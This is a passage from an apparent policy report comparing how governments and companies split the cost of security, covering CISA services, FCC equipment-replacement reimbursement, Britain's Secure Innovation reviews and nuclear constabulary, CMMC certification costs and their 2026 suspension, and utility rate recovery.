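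CISA is preparing a rule that will require infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24. The funding lapse delayed that rule too. Once it takes effect, operators will have to report these incidents and payments even if the free reviews no longer exist.

### Relying on a service funded one year at a time

Congress funds CISA's services to companies one year at a time, or for shorter periods when it cannot agree on a budget. In late 2025, CISA (2025) published a fact sheet on security services that it planned to share among operators in energy, water, health care and other sectors. The agency warned users that future delivery "depends on congressional funding cycles". A few months later, the White House proposed ending development of the program.

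CISA's automated services seem safer from disruption than its visits. The agency planned to keep shared services and urgent alerts running through the funding lapse. Reviews and penetration tests take skilled people days or weeks, so they suffer first when staff leave. Even with a stable budget, the agency can move those people to other work. The list of services may change again soon, because CISA will begin reviewing its core services within 60 days under a new strategy described in Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries* (2026).

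A company can also lose a commercial supplier, but it normally has a contract that fixes the price and the notice period. A user of free help has no such guarantee. One free penetration test is still worth having for a utility that could not have afforded one, because what it learns remains useful after the testers leave. Continuous monitoring, however, protects a company only while it runs, so a large operator would be taking a serious risk if it dismissed its own monitoring team after joining CyberSentry. CISA tells partners that the program "augments—but does not replace" their existing security.

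Some help could continue through a year of budget cuts. CISA has trained people in eligible organizations to carry out several of its assessments, according to its *Cyber Resource Hub*. States are also adding support, and a project in Texas has begun offering free tests to water utilities. But training works best for organizations with someone to train, and state help varies from place to place.

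### Cash for replacing Chinese telecom equipment

A grant can pay for something that lasts after the funding ends. Most federal cybersecurity grants for local needs go to governments. Gottumukkala's testimony mentions $91.7 million offered to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribes. Private companies receive cash less often, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet carriers, runs one large program that provides it.

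The FCC reimburses smaller carriers for removing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. Many rural carriers had bought the equipment legally because it was cheap. American officials later feared that the Chinese government could use it to spy on communications or disrupt them. Congress ordered the program in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020.

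Carriers with up to 10 million customers can qualify for reimbursement to replace equipment they obtained by June 30, 2020. A carrier first submits a cost estimate. Once the FCC approves it, the carrier claims its actual expenses for removing and destroying the old equipment and installing a comparable replacement. The carrier has a year from the first payment to finish the work, though the FCC can grant more time.

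Congress first appropriated $1.9 billion, but in 2022 the FCC approved about $5 billion in costs, leaving a shortfall of about $3 billion. The law gave priority to carriers with 2 million or fewer customers, but the FCC could offer even them only about 40 percent of their approved costs. Many carriers asked for extensions, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Replacing 40 percent of the equipment removes less than 40 percent of the danger, because a spy may need only one of the devices that remain.

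In December 2024, four years after the first appropriation, Congress let the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury to fill the gap. The FCC is to repay the loan by auctioning rights to use radio frequencies. Taxpayers still bear the cost, because the Treasury would otherwise have kept the auction proceeds. The delay also shows that cash can be as unreliable as free services when Congress approves a program before knowing its cost.

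Congress had several reasons to pay carriers to replace equipment rather than subsidize their security in general. The government had created the expense by rejecting equipment that carriers had been free to buy, so reimbursement resembled compensation. Many of the carriers served thinly populated areas and might have cut coverage if they had to pay for replacement alone. An inspector can check whether an antenna has been removed, and the spending ends once all the equipment is replaced. A general security subsidy has no clear end point, and some of it would pay for security that companies would have bought anyway.

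This narrow scope also limits what the program can achieve. In testimony to Congress, Montgomery (2026) said that a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecom networks, including those of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile. The hackers stole recordings of calls between senior officials. All three companies are too large to qualify for the reimbursement program, and replacing Huawei equipment does not stop an intruder who enters through another maker's router.

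## The case for splitting the bill, as some foreign governments do

AT&T and Verizon can pay for their own firewalls and security staff, but no company can raise an armed police force or open an intelligence agency's files. Supporters of splitting the bill argue that the state should lend its expertise and legal powers because nobody else has them, and that the company should pay some or all of the running cost because it owns the asset and profits from it. A company that pays also has a reason to ask for no more protection than it needs.

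Britain shares security costs with companies at very different scales. A technology start-up pays £500 toward a security review, while one nuclear operator pays more than £30 million a year for armed police.

### What British agencies give free

Two agencies advise British companies on protective security. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) deals with people and buildings, and is part of MI5, the domestic security service. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) deals with computer systems, and is part of GCHQ, which gathers intelligence from communications.

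Their published guidance is free. NSSIF's *Guidance*, a page for start-ups from the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund, lists NPSA guidance on subjects including risk assessment, insider threats and protecting intellectual property. The NCSC points young technology companies to advice on checking prospective partners' backgrounds and traveling abroad safely. It also offers a free kit for rehearsing the response to a cyberattack and a free service, Early Warning, that alerts organizations to signs of attack on their networks.

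Much of the advice for start-ups is part of Secure Innovation, a campaign Britain runs with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). An extra reader of a web page costs the government almost nothing, but each expert visit costs about as much as the last, and Britain asks the company to contribute to the cost of the visit.

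### The £3,000 security review

The UK government pays £2,500 of the £3,000 cost, including tax, of a Secure Innovation review, and the company pays the other £500, according to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the scheme for NPSA, the NCSC and the business department. The company chooses a reviewer from an approved list, does some preparatory work and hosts a site visit. The reviewer assesses how the company governs security, manages risk, protects its computers, deals with suppliers and partners, and responds to incidents. Only the company and selected officials see the report. There is a follow-up six months later.

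Applicants must have fewer than 250 employees, which excludes the largest AI developers. They must also work in a field the government considers sensitive, such as artificial intelligence or semiconductors, and be willing to put resources, possibly including money, into their own security.

The subsidy goes toward the review, not toward penetration testing or the measures the reviewer recommends, apart from a £300 voucher for Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic computer security. If a reviewer recommended £30,000 of improvements, the government's £2,500 would cover less than 8 percent of the combined cost of the review and improvements. Nobody audits whether the company makes the improvements, so Innovate UK does not let companies present the review as a certification.

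The scheme began as a small pilot. The University of Bristol's *UKRI Innovate UK Secure Innovations grant supported pilot initiative now open* (2024) invited start-ups to apply for a security audit worth £2,500. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* page later announced part-funded reviews for up to 500 organizations in a year. The current round has just over 300 places and closes on January 31, 2027. The government plans to support up to 1,000 organizations in total by 2029. At £2,500 each, a thousand reviews would cost the government £2.5 million, before vouchers and administration.

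All of these figures are numbers of places. The government does not appear to have published how many reviews companies have completed, so uptake is unknown.

### An armed police force that charges the sites it guards

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) takes the idea much further. It is a state police force whose armed officers guard Britain's civil nuclear sites around the clock and escort nuclear material in transit. It had more than 1,800 officers and staff in March 2026. The Civil Nuclear Police Authority, a public body, employs them and bills the operators.

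The explanatory notes to the *Energy Act 2004* (2004), the law that created the constabulary, state that charges should recover the full cost of the force's services. The operator and the authority agree on a charge, or the responsible minister sets it if they cannot.

According to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the force spent £178.7 million in the year to March 2026, or about £99,000 for each officer and staff member. Total spending rose 16 percent from the year before, mainly because pay rose, pension and insurance contributions increased, and officers joined to guard four more sites. The authority has approved £194.5 million for running costs and £14.1 million for capital spending in 2026/27.

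| Where the money came from, 2025/26 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charges for policing nuclear sites and escorting material | £145.2 million |
| Charges for policing four other energy sites | £23.7 million |
| Training, apprenticeship funds and other income | About £5 million |
| Government grant | £0.4 million |

The grant covers costs that the authority cannot charge to operators, such as some payments to staff who leave early. The government also makes interest-free loans for large purchases, and operators repay these loans over the life of the equipment. Nominally, then, taxpayers contribute less than one percent.

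In practice they contribute much more, because the state owns many of the sites. CND Salisbury's *Armed Police* (2025), a post by a local anti-nuclear group, reproduces a minister's breakdown of the charges for 2024/25. Nuclear energy companies paid £57.9 million, waste and decommissioning sites paid £80.4 million (56 percent of the total), and other sites paid £6 million. The waste and decommissioning group consists largely of companies, such as Sellafield Ltd, that belong to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body that depends heavily on government money. Charging these companies moves the expense from one public budget to another.

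Charging a state-owned site still has a purpose, since it shows the managers who decide how long to keep dangerous material there what guarding costs. But the constabulary is weaker evidence than it seems that private companies will bear the whole cost of a state guard, because the best example of an outside payer is the British nuclear generation company of EDF, which belongs to the French state. The British company's charges came to over £30 million in 2025/26.

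### Who commands the officers

Under the act's chapter on the *Civil Nuclear Constabulary*, the chief constable directs and controls the officers, even when an operator pays for them. The minister appoints the members of the police authority and must approve its choice of senior officers. The minister can also decide which sites the force protects and the minimum number of officers at each.

An operator cannot buy this service from anyone else, and it must give 18 months' notice to cancel. The police can leave only after the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the safety and security regulator, has approved the change to the site's security plan. The operator of Harwell, a former research site, gave notice in July 2025 and expects the police to leave in March 2027.

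Since 2023, the constabulary has been able to protect anyone's premises, not only those of nuclear companies, if the minister agrees that doing so serves national security, is reasonable and will not weaken nuclear policing. The minister's consent lasts up to five years at a time. In April 2025, officers took over the protection of four non-nuclear energy sites. The law's wording does not limit such protection to energy, so the operator of a British AI data center could in principle become a paying customer.

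### South Korea, Israel and Australia

Three other countries draw the line between public help and private expense through laws that impose duties on the company.

| | South Korea | Israel | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology (2006) | Regulation of Security in Public Bodies Law (1998) | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (2018) |
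| Who has duties | Holders of "national core technology" | Organizations listed in the law, including private companies | Those responsible for critical assets in 11 sectors |
| What the state supplies | Advice, training and technical help | Professional instructions from security agencies | Threat intelligence, help after incidents and emergency intervention |
| Who pays | The holder, with some discretionary support | Normally the company | The company pays for its own security; agency help is free |
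| Can the company refuse? | It can decline advice but not the required protections | No | It can decline ordinary help but not its legal duties or an emergency order |

South Korea's government can designate a technology as a "national core technology" if a leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. Its list has more than 70 entries, including methods for making memory chips. A company that holds such a technology must control access to it, and the government can fine the company if it refuses to take the required measures without good reason. The law allows the government to help with advice, training and technical support, but the company must pay for the rest.

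Public money also affects how freely a South Korean company can export its technology. A company that developed a national core technology with state research funds needs the government's approval to export it. A company that funded the research itself only has to notify the government, although the minister can still stop an export that threatens national security. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that accepted public money would face closer government control over its product.

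In Israel, a listed company employs its own security officer, who takes professional instructions from the police or the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and for most computer systems from the National Cyber Directorate. As with the British nuclear police, the company pays and the state decides how the work should be done, but in Israel the guards are on the company's own payroll.

Israel makes a large exception for its airlines, which need far heavier protection abroad than their foreign competitors. In 2013, after airline workers went on strike against an aviation agreement with the European Union, the government agreed to pay 97.5 percent of the airlines' overseas security costs. The airlines had a good argument for help because they were targeted for being Israeli, and rivals without those security costs could sell cheaper tickets. A frontier AI developer might similarly argue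 that foreign spies target it as a national asset, though its domestic rivals face the same spies.

Australia relies more on companies to protect themselves until there is an emergency. Owners of many critical assets must keep a written risk management program and report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects the asset. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, shares threat information with companies and helps them respond to attacks for free.

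If a serious cyberattack threatens the national interest and the company cannot or will not deal with it, the government can order the company to act. As a last resort, the directorate's staff can intervene directly in the company's systems, once the responsible minister has the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister. Microsoft and other technology companies objected to this power while Parliament was considering it, arguing that officials who did not know a complex system could make an attack worse. The objection would be a serious one at an AI developer, because few outsiders understand its computing clusters. It suggests that the state would have to learn those systems before an emergency for its help to be useful.

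### Whether a charge keeps companies away

Charging for a service cannot reduce enrollment if companies must accept it. Nuclear operators pay for the constabulary because the regulator will not let them go without adequate protection, and South Korean and Israeli companies have similarly little choice. But a company may try to stay out of the category the requirement covers, for example by not taking state research money to avoid South Korea's stricter export rule.

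The Secure Innovation reviews are voluntary, so they could provide a real test, but the government has published no comparison of applications with and without the £500 fee. Even a count of completed reviews would not show how many companies applied, because places are limited and Innovate UK allocates them in order of application, so a full program might have turned away dozens of companies or none.

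Price is probably a minor obstacle, given how few American defense contractors signed up for NSA's free services. The time a review takes and the prospect of a long list of expensive repairs may discourage a start-up more than £500 does. A small fee could even help by screening out companies that don't intend to act on the advice, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A fee of this size would make no difference to a frontier AI developer, but a charge on the scale of the constabulary's might. The force's policing charges averaged £13 million per site across its 13 sites in 2025/26, although that figure includes escorts and the charges varied widely between sites. A company that could refuse such a service would compare its price with that of private guards, who in Britain could not carry the same weapons.

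### Whether payment buys influence over the guard

Critics of the British model worry that a police force will go easy on the companies that pay its wages, or that the companies will keep it too small. They have some grounds, because the members of the Civil Nuclear Police Authority include executives of the companies it charges, and in 2004 the government intended industry representatives to hold a majority. An older annual report of the authority lists four industry representatives, an independent chairman and three other independent members. By the end of March 2026, independent members outnumbered industry members by five to four.

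Two of the four industry members worked for Sellafield Ltd, one for the operator of Dounreay, and one for EDF. The authority reported that no member had an interest that might conflict with the role. That judgment is generous, because the industry members' employers pay the charges the authority sets, even if the members all declared the connection properly.

The operators' influence shows mainly in the budget. The authority and the operators agree on policing requirements, and together they revise the authority's income and spending every quarter. In the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *CNPA minutes March 2025* (2025), a speaker pointed out that operators had to make considerable savings while some increases in the force's costs were unavoidable. A year later, the authority wrote that customers could afford only limited increases and that it was therefore looking for efficiencies. This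 pressure can remove waste, but it can also leave too few officers on a site.

The law protects against the second result in several ways. The minister can set minimum police numbers and settle disputes over charges, the regulator can refuse a security plan that relies on too few police, and the chief constable keeps day-to-day command. The published record contains no case of an operator directing officers or blocking a deployment, though security rules would probably keep such a case out of public documents.

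Taxpayer funding would not remove budget pressure, as CISA's staff losses show. The constabulary's income has grown while CISA's has come under threat, partly because the law lets the constabulary charge its full costs and most of its money does not depend on an annual vote. An AI developer that wants reliable protection might therefore prefer to pay for it.

### The evidence on results

The constabulary has better evidence of its performance than any other arrangement described here, because an outside regulator tests it. Each year, the Office for Nuclear Regulation evaluates exercises in which the force responds to a simulated attack. It graded all of them "adequate" in 2025/26. The force also reports that it kept more than 90 percent of its officers fit and available for deployment throughout the year.

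These results show that the officers can do the job they train for. But a force paid by the taxpayer could pass the same exercises, so the results are not evidence that charging the operators makes the officers any better. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar sites that are funded differently, and no such comparison seems to exist.

The constabulary did less well on its own digital security. The regulator inspected how the constabulary's leaders managed cyber risk and sent an enforcement letter with one formal issue and six supporting observations. Most of the criticism concerned oversight and reporting, and the regulator did not find that the technical defenses had failed. The authority is spending £300,000 on three specialist posts in response. This weakness matters for any plan to copy the model at an AI company, where a thief is more likely to break in through the network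 than to enter the site.

There is no published evidence on the outcomes of the security reviews. Innovate UK collects questionnaires from participating companies to measure changes in behavior, and the six-month follow-up could show how much of the advice they took. Even if Innovate UK published the results, they would depend partly on self-reporting.

Evidence from the other three countries is no stronger. South Korean authorities announce how many technology leaks they detect, but that number can rise because theft has increased or because investigators have improved. Israel keeps most details of its protective work secret. Australia counts the incidents companies report, which reveals little about the attacks its rules prevented. None of the three appears to have published a study that separates the effect of its cost-sharing from that of its legal duties.

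## The case for making the company pay, as with certification of defense contractors

A machine shop that makes missile parts keeps the Pentagon's drawings on its computers. The shop chose this work and profits from it, and it can make tractor parts instead if protecting the drawings costs too much. Supporters of making the company pay see security as a condition of doing sensitive business, like insurance or safe wiring, so they argue that the company should bear the cost and recover what it can in its prices.

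The buyer may end up paying much of the bill, but through a price it can compare with other bids. A company spending its own money also has a reason to look for the cheapest way to meet the standard, such as keeping sensitive files on fewer computers. A subsidy would weaken that incentive and be unfair to competitors that had already met the standard at their own expense.

The US Defense Department built its contractor certification scheme, CMMC, on the view that the company should pay. Its proposed rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), said that certain contractors would have to reach a particular CMMC level "as a condition of contract award". The department began applying the scheme in November 2025 but suspended its most demanding steps in July 2026, mainly because small companies complained about the cost.

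### Three levels and a four-step timetable

CMMC protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is non-public material that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive and includes technical drawings and specifications. Procurement officials choose the CMMC level based on the information the contractor will handle. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the department designed the levels.

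| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses the company | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself, or an accredited outside firm if the CUI is defense-related | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessment center | Every three years |

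Companies at Levels 2 and 3 must also affirm every year that they still meet the requirements. An outside assessor reads a company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures.

The department planned to introduce the levels in four steps over three years, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The first step, self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, began on November 10, 2025, and is the only one in force. Outside assessments at Level 2 were due to follow in November 2026 and Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and the scheme was to cover all applicable contracts a year after that.

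### Why self-assessment was not enough

Contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) have had to meet most of these requirements since 2017. For eight years the Pentagon largely relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently protect CUI as required. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

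All ten companies were handling government information under rules they had agreed to follow, though ten is a small sample and a company can break the rules by missing one requirement out of 110. Self-assessment also discourages companies from looking hard for their own weaknesses, since one that does may lose work to a competitor that doesn't. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) accepts self-assessment as part of the evidence but argues that it cannot replace an independent check.

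The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, including a contractor that bills for work while hiding its failure to meet security terms. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and a related company. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations included missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and the storage of defense information with a cloud provider that ILC had not properly checked. The government did not allege a breach. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security vendor Hive Systems, mentions two smaller settlements, $4.6 million from MORSE Corp and $875,000 from Georgia Tech Research Corporation.

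A $13 million settlement is more than a hundred times the Pentagon's estimate of what an outside assessment costs a small company, so the threat of one should encourage honesty. But the ILC case concerned claims going back to January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. A foreign service could have copied every drawing in that time, and no payment would undo that. An assessment before the contract begins can find the weakness in time to protect the drawings.

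Suspending outside assessments leaves the government more dependent on False Claims Act lawsuits. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, warn contractors that their own statements about security may now face closer scrutiny. An outside assessment would have given an honest company some protection against accusations of misreporting its security.

### What certification costs

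The Defense Department's cost estimates range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. The department expected a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 to cost about $102,000, with roughly $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation, documents and employees' time. Since a certificate normally lasts three years, that comes to about $34,000 a year. In a paperwork filing, the department estimated that each certification would take about 526 hours of work, or a quarter of one employee's year.

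These figures leave out the cost of the security measures, such as encryption, new login tools and security staff. The department reasoned that contractors were already required to have these measures, so CMMC added only the cost of proving that they did. That is a fair way to measure what a new rule adds, and it avoids blaming CMMC for costs that some companies had avoided by ignoring their contracts. But a company that has never worked for the Pentagon was under no earlier requirement, so it must pay for both the measures and the proof.

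Other estimates are higher, mostly because they include more.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, small company at Level 2 | About $102,000 | Assessor's fee, preparation, documents and staff time |
| Fractional CISO, a security consultancy | $30,000 to $75,000 | Assessor's fee alone |
| Quote to SmartCert, a company of five people | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass |
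| Small Business Administration | Up to about $594,000 | Total cost, including the security measures |

Fractional CISO's *Three Ways to Fix CMMC For Small Businesses* suggests that the department was optimistic even about the costs it counted, since the official $31,000 fee is near the bottom of the consultancy's range. The article adds that companies receiving CUI by email must move to a government-grade version of their office software, which has historically cost 40 to 70 percent more per user. *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, also says the department underestimated the cost of compliance. In March 2026 the office was still asking small businesses what certification had cost them, so the estimates rest more on forecasts and quotes than on a broad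 record of what companies have paid.

### Who finally pays

A contractor can recover security spending from the government in two main ways. Under a cost-based contract, the government reimburses allowable costs, meaning those that procurement rules let the contractor charge. Security that protects the whole company usually counts as overhead, which the company spreads across all its work. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor must absorb any added expense until it can raise its price in the next bid.

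Suppose a firm spends $200,000 on certification and the security it requires. Cost-based defense contracts make up 40 percent of its business, fixed-price defense contracts another 40 percent, and commercial work the remaining 20 percent. If the firm spreads the expense proportionally across its business, the government directly pays about $80,000 through the cost-based contracts.

The firm allocates another $80,000 to its fixed-price contracts. If those contracts have two years left and the certificate lasts three, about $53,000 comes out of the firm's profits, and it can try to recover the other $27,000 in its next bids. It allocates the last $40,000 to commercial work, where customers have little reason to pay extra for a Pentagon certificate. The firm must also pay the full $200,000 before it recovers anything.

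Pentagon officials expected the department to pay a large share of the cost. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), an official named Bostjanick said contractors were "going to pass it on to the government". Her office was working with the department's pricing experts so that program managers could budget for the increase. Making the company pay can therefore move the cost from a security budget to a weapons budget, with taxpayers still paying it.

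Reimbursement is not guaranteed, however. Companies asked the Pentagon to state in its rules that the cost of renewing a certificate would be reimbursable, but it declined. Even under a cost-based contract, a company must document the expense and show that the contract permits it.

Direct reimbursement of security costs is also becoming less common. An executive order of April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default across the executive branch. A Pentagon memo in September kept cost-based contracts for research and development of major systems but otherwise treated them as exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*. More contractors will have to recover security costs by winning bids at higher prices.

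Whether companies can pass on the cost of certification depends on their competitors. If every bidder needs a new certificate, they can all raise their prices. But a large company can spread the cost of one assessment over far more sales than a small one, and a company that already has a certificate may not need to raise its price. CSIS points out that a newcomer must finance its systems, training and assessment before it can compete for a first contract.

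Subcontractors are in a weaker position because they sell to a prime contractor, which holds the government contract. The prime can demand certification and still refuse to pay more for the parts. CSIS reports that primes have increasingly demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case it does later. This reduces the prime's risk, but the supplier has to pay for the certification.

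### Small firms and scarce assessors

The quote to SmartCert was almost $40,000 for each of its five employees. A frontier AI developer could easily afford the total, but a five-person company might reasonably give up defense work rather than pay it. In its July announcement, SBA (2026) called certification an "untenable barrier" and said the program affected more than 100,000 small businesses. The Defense Department said recent data confirmed that the program was forcing innovative companies out.

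It is harder to establish how many contractors have left because of CMMC. A critic quoted in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Will DOD’s New Cybersecurity Program Stifle Small Businesses* cited department statistics showing a 43 percent loss of small contractors between 2016 and 2022. CMMC cannot have caused much of that, because the department did not begin phasing it into contracts until November 2025. The underlying security standard applied for most of the period and may have contributed, along with many other things. GAO treats departures because of CMMC as a risk the department should plan for but does not count them.

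Companies leaving defense work could hurt the military even if each one is small. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that her company needs outside specialists for work such as heat treatment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports her warning that if those specialists cannot meet the requirements, an already limited supply chain could lose essential skills. The government would then face higher prices or late deliveries because of the security requirements, regardless of what its accounts recorded as the cost of certification.

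The evidence of an assessor shortage is firmer. In December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. In a paperwork filing, the department expected 10,942 Level 2 certifications a year, though one commenter objected that this did not match the department's proposed rule. At that rate each firm would complete about 119 a year. If each assessment needed three assessors, every assessor would have to start about one new assessment a week.

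Assessors can charge more because they are scarce. A contractor named Lienert told ExecutiveGov that customers and taxpayers would eventually pay the premium, and said a practice assessment alone had cost $40,000. More assessors may enter the market if prices stay high, and another 28 firms were partway through approval in December 2025. But a firm has little reason to train people for assessments that the government may postpone. The department suspended an earlier CMMC pilot in 2021 to rewrite the rules.

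CMMC officials planned to manage shortages by waiving the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the program, and recommended that the department plan for the shortage itself. The department agreed in March 2026, and four months later it suspended outside assessments for everyone.

### The suspension of July 2026

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, announced the suspension on July 13. She wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industrial base quickly. During the suspension, officials may require only self-assessments at Level 1 or 2, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. They must remove demands for other assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors must still meet the security requirements, and the government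 still inspects selected companies itself.

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, supported cutting duplicate paperwork but argued that a market of private assessors is the opposite of bureaucracy. The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping the system it runs.

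Contractors could respond, and the department received more than 1,100 submissions. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports Davies's statement that over half supported the suspension. Respondents chose to take part, so their views may not represent those of all contractors.

Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes a Federal News Network investigation based on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some complained about assessors' fees. Most of these expenses come from the security standard, which the CMMC suspension did not change.

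The suspension may save companies little, judging by the official figures. If a small company faces the SBA's highest total of $594,000, and the outside assessment accounts for $102,000 of that (the department's figure), suspending the assessment leaves $492,000, or 83 percent. The company would save less than $102,000, because it still has to assess itself and keep records. The comparison is rough because the two agencies calculated their figures separately, but it suggests that the government gave up independent checks without removing the main cost to companies that had yet to meet the standard.

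MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which most respondents were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it. Their spending on cybersecurity had largely stayed the same. Redspin sells assessments and may attract respondents who want them, but the result fits CSIS's account of prime contractors using certification to limit their own risk. A supplier may therefore have to pay for a certificate that the government no longer requires.

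The department's review was supposed to take 60 days. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term options, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards, and a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had not yet approved any of them, and outside assessments were still suspended when the House subcommittee met on November 18.

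### Helping small firms without paying for everyone

Even if companies should pay for their own security, the government can lend them money for the upfront cost. CSIS proposes ten-year government loans that small contractors could repay gradually through the prices of their contracts. It also suggests forgiving some loans if companies meet performance targets, which would turn those loans into grants.

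Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have grant or cost-sharing programs that can pay for CMMC compliance. The federal government offers help in kind, including NSA's free services, which meet a few of the requirements. Project Spectrum, a free Defense Department program of training and advice, had 21,535 participating companies in July 2025. Its advisers can help a company write the security documents it needs, but the company must still buy the equipment.

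The Small Business Cybersecurity Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, proposed a tax credit for companies with fewer than 50 employees. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *How Congress, DOD Can Help Small Businesses Meet New Cyber Rules*, the credit would cover 30 percent of compliance costs, up to $50,000. SmartCert would reach that limit and still pay about $150,000. Companies would also receive the credit only after spending the money, and those that owe little tax would gain little from it unless the government refunded the unused part.

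The department could reduce contractors' costs without a subsidy by labeling less information as CUI. When officials mark a whole package of documents as sensitive because of a few pages, the contractor has to secure all of it and every system that handles it. The officials don't pay for those systems, so they have little reason to limit what they label. SmartCert's chief executive, Lyndon Lattie, told the subcommittee that the department's own task force saw clearer marking as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

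Giddens asked for a way to get an answer directly from the government by a set deadline when a marking is unclear. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own systems to store them. The Defense Department has been testing such a service, which had 75 participants in July 2025. Giddens thought the approach could help but would not cover everything, because machinists still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

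## The case for charging customers, as electric utilities do

Supporters of charging customers argue that people who depend on a protected service should pay for its protection. Electricity customers benefit when the power stays on, and the cost to each of them is usually small. Households cannot get their power lines from anyone else, so a utility that raises its prices to pay for security takes much less risk than a machine shop, which may lose its next bid. Because customers cannot refuse to pay, a regulator checks that the spending is justified.

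Money from customer charges is steadier than CISA's yearly budget, because a utility can keep charging customers for a security team if its regulator approves.

### How a utility recovers its costs

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and state commissions generally regulate local lines and retail prices. Both usually begin with the revenue requirement, the total that a utility may collect from customers in a year:

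Revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is the money that investors have put into power lines, computers and other assets and have not yet recovered. Depreciation repays that money a little each year, and the allowed return compensates lenders and shareholders for supplying it. If a utility has $200 million of operating expenses, $40 million of depreciation, $30 million of taxes and an 8 percent return on a $1 billion rate base ($80 million), it may collect $350 million, or $700 from each of 500,000 customers.

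If the utility spends another $10 million on security guards, customers repay that expense once, at $20 each, and the utility makes no profit on it. If it spends the $10 million on fences and cameras, the money counts as an investment. It enters the rate base and earns a return until customers have repaid it. A utility can therefore earn more by buying a server than by renting the same computing power. This matters for cybersecurity because companies now rent much of the software and monitoring they once bought.

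Cost recovery, a regulator's permission to collect an expense from customers, depends on whether the expense was prudent, meaning that a reasonable manager would have spent the money given what was known at the time. A utility can recover the cost of a sensible precaution even if the attack never comes, but not the cost of a system it carelessly bought at twice the market price.

FERC's *Order Accepting and Suspending Tariff Revisions, Subject to Refund* (2025) shows how this works in an ordinary case unrelated to security. New York Transco, which owns high-voltage lines, charges customers under a formula it updates every year. It asked to add several kinds of operating expense to the formula and to earn a 10.9 percent return on shareholders' investment. FERC allowed the new expense categories and noted that opponents could challenge the prudence of particular costs in the annual review.

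The parties disagreed more about the return. New York City and other consumer representatives corrected one of the company's financial models and got a median return of 8.36 percent. The company's proposed return would have cost customers about $8.3 million more a year than the existing returns. FERC ordered a hearing and let the company charge the higher return in the meantime, subject to refund.

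Customers' representatives find security expenses harder to challenge than other expenses. They can compare the price of a transformer with what other utilities paid, but a utility has good reason to keep the details of its defenses out of public documents. FERC lets utilities file sensitive details confidentially, which protects the grid but leaves fewer people able to challenge the expense.

### Paying for mandatory security

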